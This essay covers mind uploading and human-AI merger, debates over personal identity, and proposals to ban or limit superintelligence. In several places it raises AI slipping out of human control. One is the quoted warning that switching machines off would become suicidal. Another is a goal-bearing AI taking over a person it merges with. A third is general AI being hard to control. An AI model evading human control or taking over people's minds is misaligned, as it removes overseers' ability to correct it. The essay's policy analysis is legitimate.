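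The philosopher Susan Schneider warns in Nautilus' *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (2019), an excerpt from her book *Artificial You*, that if chips can't support consciousness, anyone who replaces the parts of the brain responsible for it will end their life as a conscious being. A "zombie" that behaves the same way will take their place. The warning doesn't rule out chips elsewhere in the brain, or artificial layers that leave the whole brain in place.

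### Would it be you?

Even if the program is conscious, philosophers disagree about who it is. On the *biological* view, a person survives only as long as their brain or living body does, so Moravec's patient dies. On the *psychological* view, a person survives if their memories and other mental states continue in the right way, with earlier states causing later ones, so the patient lives. Patternism is a version of the psychological view that treats the mind as the program a brain runs.

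Derek Parfit argued that identity isn't what matters in survival. Suppose surgeons divide a brain and put each half into a new body, and both halves work. The two people can't both be identical to the original, because they are not identical to each other. But if only one half had worked, the original would seem to have survived, and it would be strange if the success of the second half killed him. According to Chalmers, Parfit concluded that the original has the same special relation to both people, and that this relation matters whether or not either of them is him.

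In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers that Chalmers cites, 34% leaned towards a psychological view of personal identity and 17% towards a biological one. The survey asked about a teletransporter that destroys travellers and rebuilds them from new matter, though not about uploading. Among all respondents, 38% said the traveller survives and 31% said the traveller dies. Even among supporters of the psychological view, 22% said the traveller dies.

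### Faster, and with a survivor

Chalmers tests these views on a man called Dave. Each month a surgeon replaces 1% of Dave's brain with silicon that works the same way, and after 100 months none of the original is left. If changing 1% can't turn Dave into somebody else, he is still Dave after every month, including the hundredth. Someone could reply that survival comes in degrees and that Dave slowly dies, but then the normal replacement of matter in the brain might be slowly killing everyone.

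Now suppose the surgeon takes hours instead of years, then minutes, then seconds. It is hard to find a speed at which the procedure starts to kill Dave, so perhaps he would survive even if the surgeon replaced his whole brain at once. The best reply is that the stages in between matter, just as replacing a ship's planks one by one preserves the ship, while building a replica from scratch makes a new one.

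If the scanner instead leaves the original unharmed, there are two people, BioDave and DigiDave. It seems natural that BioDave is Dave and keeps his house and friends. If DigiDave isn't Dave while BioDave is alive, killing BioDave can hardly turn DigiDave into Dave, so by this argument instant replacement is death.

So two plausible arguments give opposite answers about the same operation. A *closest-continuer* theory avoids the conflict. On this theory, Dave survives as whoever is most closely connected to him, and that is DigiDave only if BioDave is gone. An awkward consequence is that somebody could turn DigiDave into Dave by killing BioDave. Chalmers leans towards thinking that people would survive instant replacement, but would hesitate to try it. He is reasonably confident that they would survive gradual replacement.

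Schneider argues against patternism with a case in which the original person survives the copying. In Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*, Jake Sullivan has an inoperable brain tumour and pays a company to copy his mind into an android. He expects to wake up cured, but he is still in the scanner and still ill, while the android goes off to live his life. Jake and the android have the same pattern and are plainly two people, so having Jake's pattern can't be enough to make somebody Jake.

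Schneider suggests that a person might also need an unbroken path through space and time. The man who climbs out of the scanner has one, but the android doesn't. She writes that this requirement would rule out any kind of uploading as a way to survive. It certainly rules out Jake's scan, but whether it rules out replacing neurons with chips inside the brain is less clear, because the patient's path is never broken.

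The table compares the views, assuming that the new brain is conscious.

| View | Gradual replacement | Instant replacement | Copy made, original kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | Death | Death | Survival in the old body |
| Psychological | Survival | Survival | Two candidates, neither clearly better |
| Closest continuer | Survival | Survival | Survival in the old body |
| Parfit | What matters continues | What matters continues | What matters continues in both |
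| Pattern plus unbroken path | Arguably survival | Death | Survival in the old body |

Asking a copy whether it is still you wouldn't settle the question. In Partisan Review (2000), Kurzweil imagined his own copy recalling his childhood in Queens and announcing that the technology really works. The copy would say this whether or not Kurzweil had survived.

Patternists can reply to Schneider by adopting Parfit's view and saying that Jake continues as both people. This leaves awkward legal questions, such as Searle's about who would own the house if somebody made a million copies. In *Personal Identity and Uploading*, Mark Walker offers another reply, which distinguishes a type from its tokens, as a novel differs from its printed copies. Uploading destroys the token but saves the type, and he thinks people may have good reason to accept that trade. This could comfort somebody who wants their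 work or character to continue, but it doesn't help Jake, who still has a tumour.

### Betting on a theory

Agar thinks people should refuse to upload even if they find Kurzweil more convincing than Searle. If you are 80% sure that an upload would be conscious, uploading carries a 20% risk of death, which Agar considers far too high for healthy people who could live for centuries with safer treatments.

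The odds alone don't support him. If staying biological is worth 1, death 0 and a successful upload *u*, uploading is worth 0.8*u* on average, so it is the better bet whenever *u* is above 1.25. Kurzweil promises far more than a 25% improvement.

Agar needs a further argument that the extra benefit is small, and he has one. Most people wouldn't value $100 million at a hundred times $1 million, and few of their present desires require a mind millions of times more powerful. Such a mind might also stop caring about what they love. He suspects that parents would find the prospect of no longer caring about their children as chilling as that of being unable to protect them. (Neil Levy objected that Agar's rule for choosing can't guide action, as IEET reports.)

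The bet is also hard to apply to a merger, because there is no particular day on which a person would make it. Agar's warning applies once circuits replace the brain as the main carrier of a person's mind, and he admits that this point may be vague. In Kurzweil's scenario, people would pass it in the 2030s, after many small upgrades. Schneider, in *The Future of the Mind*, imagines a person getting one chip for working memory, another years later for the internet, and so on, and asks, "At what point will you even be you?"

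### A millionth of a mind

After the millionfold expansion that Kurzweil expects, the biological share of a person's mind would be equivalent to 42 minutes of an eighty-year life.

The argument from gradual replacement doesn't cover expansion. If Dave survives, it is because each new part does the same job as the old one. Expansion adds parts that do new jobs, so someone could accept everything Chalmers says about Dave and still think that a millionfold expansion would produce a different person.

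On the biological view, expansion is safer than uploading because the brain stays alive, but the person is still only the brain, attached to a much larger machine. On the psychological view, the person could be the whole mind if it developed from them in the right way. Chalmers thinks someone could survive even a complete change of mental architecture if it happened one component at a time, with reasonable psychological continuity at every stage.

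How the artificial part came about therefore matters more than its size. Artificial layers that started out blank and learned by working with one person's brain would be a fairly good case of growth, like a child's brain maturing. Connecting a person to an AI that already had its own knowledge and goals would be more like a supermarket chain taking over a village shop, even if the old sign stayed up. Kurzweil's order of events makes such a takeover a real danger, because he expects AI to match people before they can merge with it.

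This also affects the problem of speed, since a fast machine would have to make most decisions from a model of what its slow human part wants. A patternist could say that this model had become the person if it had formed gradually as part of the person's own thinking, but a model that engineers fitted from outside would be closer to an assistant who knows the person's tastes.

Kurzweil's belief that humans are the beings who go beyond their limits doesn't settle whether a merged or copied person would still be you. A machine with no human part could also go beyond its limits, and a trait that all humans share can't show that a particular human has survived.

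Some advocates expect individual identity to dissolve anyway. In a dialogue from chapter 7 of *The Singularity Is Near*, the Molly of 2104 can readily change who she is and sometimes merges her thoughts and identity with another person's. Moravec expected people eventually to remember mostly other people's experiences. If someone exchanged a tenth of their memories each year, they would feel like the same person from one year to the next, but only about 0.5% of their original memories would remain after fifty years. A chain of small changes would still connect the later person to the original. Whether the original has survived depends on whether that chain is enough or the later person must also resemble them.

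People would therefore have the best chance of surviving if they expanded slowly enough to integrate each addition into their existing selves. That would be difficult if the artificial part doubled every year, because each doubling adds as much as all the earlier growth combined. Anyone who slowed down to remain the same person would fall behind those who didn't, and behind machines that had no earlier self to preserve.

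## Should people merge, hand over or hold AI back?

People who agree about what AI can do may still want different things from it. Kurzweil wants people to merge with AI because he values growth beyond human limits. Moravec and Sutton can accept handing the future to machines because they care more about whether intelligence flourishes than about who has it. Others would hold AI back to protect safety, equality or human control.

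### Joy's remedy and Kurzweil's reply

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, made the best-known early case for holding AI back. In 1998 he met Kurzweil, who was arguing with Searle about whether people would fuse with robots. Kurzweil gave Joy part of his forthcoming book, which quoted a warning that people would let machines make more and more decisions, because machines made better ones, until switching them off would amount to suicide. If a small elite kept control of the machines instead, everybody else might end up as domestic animals. Joy then learned that the writer of the warning was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people. He thought Kaczynski criminally insane but saw some merit in the argument.

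Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, worried most about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, because their products, unlike bombs, could copy themselves. Nuclear weapons also need rare materials and large plants, whereas a small group might need only knowledge to misuse the newer technologies. Joy considered defensive shields, such as an immune system of tiny machines for the whole biosphere, but concluded that they would be at least as dangerous as the threats they were meant to stop. He therefore proposed "relinquishment", giving up the most dangerous technologies and even the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

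Joy also questioned Kurzweil's goal of near immortality, which he thought might not be the best thing to want. Borrowing from the French writer Jacques Attali, he contrasted a utopia of eternity with one of fraternity, in which people find happiness in the happiness of others. He thought nobody should pursue near immortality without considering the added risk of extinction.

Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, accepted that the dangers were real and said he had helped bring them to Joy's attention. He even defended Joy against sceptics. In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil recalled a panelist who said that nobody would see self-replicating nanomachines for a hundred years. Kurzweil replied that what would take a century at the current rate of progress would take only 25 years. By that estimate, such machines would have arrived by about 2026, but nobody has built one yet.

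But he rejected Joy's remedy of giving up whole fields. He argued that it would mean telling cancer patients that researchers had cancelled their treatments. It would also be "economic suicide" for any country that tried it, and would drive research underground, where terrorists might end up with a monopoly on the expertise. He added that nobody could cancel nanotechnology as a single project, because engineers in almost every industry are making things smaller. He preferred "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as designing nanomachines that have to fetch their copying instructions from a secure central server, so that people could stop them multiplying.

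Kurzweil was reassured by the record of computer viruses, which he estimated do less than a thousandth as much harm as computers and networks do good. But these viruses seldom kill anyone, so defenders can learn from each attack. He expected a far more intense response to anything lethal. That is plausible, but even an intense response to the first outbreak could come too late.

Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy* excerpts a different objection from the computer scientist Michael Dertouzos. He argued that people still can't say whether cars have been good for society on balance, so they can hardly judge in advance which technologies to give up. This is true, but the same ignorance should also make them less confident about going ahead.

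Kurzweil thought that he and Joy differed only about how narrowly to restrict technology. Narrow restrictions are hard to design for AI, because the skills that make a general AI useful, such as planning and programming, would also make it hard to control. With nanomachines, engineers can prevent the machines from copying themselves and keep nearly everything else they do.

### Would a ban only change who gets there first?

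Vinge had already argued in 1993 that bans would fail. Even if every government were terrified of superhuman machines, he wrote, each advance in automation brings such a large economic and military advantage that forbidding such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He thought people could still influence how the singularity began, much as a small nudge can affect where an avalanche starts. Max More, a founder of the transhumanist movement, made much the same argument in reply to Joy in *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (More, 2000). Governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are relatively easy to detect, so he called relinquishment a "utopian fantasy" and its enforcement a "frightening dystopia".

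Whether Vinge is right depends on what the racers want. Suppose a company scores 3 if it and its only rival both hold back, 1 if both race, and 0 if it holds back alone. If racing alone scores 4, the company should race whatever its rival does, as Vinge expected. But if it fears superintelligence enough to score racing alone at only 2, it should hold back if its rival will too. With those scores, it should still race if it thinks its rival is less than 50% likely to hold back.

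Several of the people in the race describe the second situation. A press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, cites Hassabis as saying in January 2026 that he would support a pause if other companies and countries paused as well. A month later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also backed an attempt to slow down on similar terms. Such promises are easy to make while nobody else has agreed. But if the two men mean them, the main obstacle is trust, which inspections can help build.

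Joy's precedent was the United States' unilateral decision to give up biological weapons, which it had concluded would be easy for terrorists and hostile states to copy. A treaty banning them followed in 1972. Joy called this a "shining example", but the Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. The United States lost little by abstaining because it had other weapons, but a country that abstained from superintelligence while a rival built it might lose far more.

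Joy expected inspection to be harder for commercial technologies, because inspectors have to tell forbidden work from legitimate work. Training a leading AI model is difficult to hide because it takes a huge data centre, but that may not last. If better software keeps halving the computing needed to train a given model every four and a half months, a job that needs 100,000 chips now will need about 400 in three years. A ban on research would slow the fall in computing needs, but people would still know the methods they had already learned.

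A ban that only delayed superintelligence might still be worth having, especially for people who hope to merge with it. Kurzweil's nanobots are likely to arrive well after human-level AI, so a pause of ten or twenty years could determine whether people get the chance to merge. But *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Altman thinks the next generation of AI models might make nanobots possible. In that case, a pause would delay the nanobots too.

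### Four proposals

Four recent proposals would limit superintelligence in different ways.

| Proposal | What it rules out | For how long | Place of humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Developing superintelligence | Until it is safe and the public agrees | They decide whether anyone builds it |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | AI that matches people across a broad range of tasks | Permanently | They remain the most capable minds |
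| Humanist superintelligence | AI that people can't control | Permanently | They control machines better than they are in particular fields |
| Altman's limits | AI too far ahead of people | Until people get smarter | They can still follow what AI does |

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, launched its *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Its more than 71,000 signatories include Hinton, Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon, and Barack Obama's former adviser Susan Rice.

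Another signatory, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, called the statement a demand for adequate safety measures rather than a ban in the usual sense. The forum post *New statement calls for not building superintelligence* likewise interprets it as forbidding only actions with a substantial chance of directly producing superintelligence. That would leave most AI development unaffected, but nobody knows which training run would produce superintelligence.

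*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reports a national poll that the institute released with the statement. The poll found that 64% of Americans wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, while 5% supported the current unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that 95% don't want a race to superintelligence. That doesn't follow, because someone can want more regulation and still want to win the race.

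The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would go much further. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI whose abilities "match or exceed" human ones across a broad range of tasks, or which could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Most researchers call AI that matches people AGI, so the permanent ban would begin well short of superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules, and would punish violations with up to 20 years in prison. The sponsors justify it partly on democratic grounds. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, an announcement from Sanders's office, Sanders said that the people of the world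 must determine the future, not "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs".

Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that the bill is drafted to ban developing, possessing or funding any system with even one of six "precursor" traits. The first is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, which today's models can already automate by the sponsors' own account. The criticism is fair for a bill meant to target superintelligence, but preventing a runaway would require intervening at about this stage. Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone, which he thinks might attract Republicans. The full bill faces long odds in Congress, as *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reported at its unveiling.

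Taken literally, the bill would also forbid Kurzweil's merger of people with AI. Speech implants for paralysed people would presumably stay legal, but artificial layers that could think as well as a person across many fields would count as superintelligence, even if they were connected to a brain.

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, wants to keep building AI. *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) uses "superintelligence" for AI that goes far beyond human performance. His Project Syndicate article, *Toward Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), recommends superintelligence in particular domains, which "must forever remain unequivocally subordinate to humanity". By Bostrom's definition, a machine that excels in only one domain isn't superintelligent, so Suleyman is partly proposing not to build superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. *Microsoft superintelligence team promises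 to keep humans in charge* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that Microsoft would give up some capability to keep people in control. The plan is a modern version of Good's docile machine, and it needs competitors to give up some capability too.

It also needs a clear line between people and AI. A user who reposted *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong feared that ranking humans above AI could become an excuse to dismiss every ethical concern about digital minds. An uploaded person would be a digital mind with a human past, and somebody whose thinking was mostly artificial would be on both sides of the line.

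Altman's proposal to limit how much more intelligent than people AI may become is the most surprising, since he wrote in 2017 that a merger was probably people's best hope. In a podcast released on 6 December 2026, he said that the world was "on the eve of the singularity", though he had said in July that it was already in it. Tom Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, reports that Altman now wants the limit so that people "can still understand and make good predictions about the future". Altman called this a regretful conclusion for a natural accelerationist. According to 凤凰网's Chinese translation of the interview, he also said that the AI industry had in effect been offering people a life like that of a "happy pet", with wealth in exchange for their freedom and agency, and that this was the wrong direction.

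He doesn't think the limit has to last forever, "because I think people will get smarter", so it would loosen as people improve. Nobody has a unit for measuring it. Mathematicians already need months to work through some of what AI produces, so by one reasonable test AI has passed the limit in mathematics, though it may be far below it in other fields. Limits on the speed of self-improvement would be easier to specify, because companies can at least time how long each gain takes.

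### Those a merger would leave out

If people do merge with AI, some won't be able to afford it. Kurzweil expects the price to fall as it did for phones. The chips will likely get cheaper that way, but surgeons' time doesn't, so cheap enhancement probably depends on devices that need no surgery. Vinge noted that losers in today's competition can copy the winners' tricks and join their enterprises. People too poor to merge couldn't copy the enhancements that gave the winners their advantage.

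Others would refuse. In an online YouGov survey in February 2024, one in five adults across 17 markets said they would consider a brain chip if such chips were commercially available. Inside BCI reports that the share was highest in India, at 38%, compared with 11% in the United States and Britain, but YouGov surveyed only city dwellers in India.

These figures are a poor guide to how many people would merge. The 20% figure seems too high an estimate, since people who would "consider" a chip may still decide against it. The question, as reported, also included no particular benefit. It was about a chip in the brain, and someone who refused that might still accept a cap or a spray. People's answers may change once their colleagues have the device.

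Competition at work could then press people to join. Suppose two equally good candidates want a promotion worth $20,000. Getting an implant takes money, time and risk worth $3,000 in total, and raises a candidate's chance from 50% to 80% if the other has none. That is an average gain of $6,000 before subtracting the $3,000. If the rival already has an implant, getting one raises the other candidate's chance from 20% back to 50%, which is also worth $6,000. So both get implants, and each ends up with the same 50% chance as before but $3,000 worse off, even though nobody forced them. Their employer and its customers might gain if the implants also improved the work, but the candidates have the same problem as Vinge's racing companies.

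A law against asking job applicants about implants would help a little. It wouldn't stop an employer from rewarding whoever produced the most.

### Would enhancement stay voluntary?

In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres argue that the ideal of merging with machines descends from eugenics, the movement to improve humanity by controlling who has children. "TESCREAL" is an acronym for seven overlapping ideologies, including belief in the Singularity and transhumanism, which favours using technology to go beyond human limits. One link is the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and became president of Britain's Eugenics Society two years later. Gebru and Torres think the newer movements kept some of eugenics' assumptions about which people are superior, and that the pursuit of AGI, though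 justified by promises of utopia, harms people who are already marginalised.

Huxley's career doesn't prove that merging is wrong, any more than Lemaître's priesthood counted against his theory of the universe. The charge about assumptions is more serious because, whatever the idea's history, anyone who thinks greater intelligence makes a being better has a reason to value unenhanced people less.

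Transhumanists reply that enhancement would be voluntary, whereas American states sterilised tens of thousands of people under eugenic laws, many of them against their will. In a 2001 essay, Sandberg defended this individual choice as "morphological freedom", the right to change one's own body or leave it alone. This is a good answer to the comparison with forced sterilisation, but a weaker one to the case of the candidates for promotion, because nobody doubted that they had the right to refuse.

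A choice is truly voluntary only if people can live decently after saying no. They can lose that option without being coerced, as Dertouzos's example of cars shows. Nobody is forced to buy a car, but once enough people had one, planners built towns where life without a car is hard. Unenhanced people could likewise keep all their legal rights but find that contracts, courts and elections moved too fast for them to take part.

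Joy feared that genetic engineering could divide people into "several separate and unequal species" and so undermine the equality on which democracy rests. The danger is real, but political equality has never depended on equal intelligence: a professor and somebody who can't read each have one vote. Enhanced people could keep respecting that rule, but they would have less need to. Governments have listened to ordinary people partly because they needed their work, taxes and military service, and an elite that had merged with AI might need none of these. Unenhanced people would then depend on the goodwill that Kurzweil promises them.

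People who choose not to merge with AI would be safer if they secured protections while they still had bargaining power. These could include a guaranteed income, a right to deal with public offices without an implant, and a veto over changes to either. The veto would give them little protection, though, if they couldn't understand the changes they were voting on.

Altman's limit has the same problem, because he hasn't said which people AI must not outrun. If the limit is based on the cleverest enhanced people, it will rise with them, and everyone else will lose the understanding it was supposed to protect. If it is based on unenhanced people, they will keep that understanding, but the limit will also hold back the artificial part of anyone who merges.
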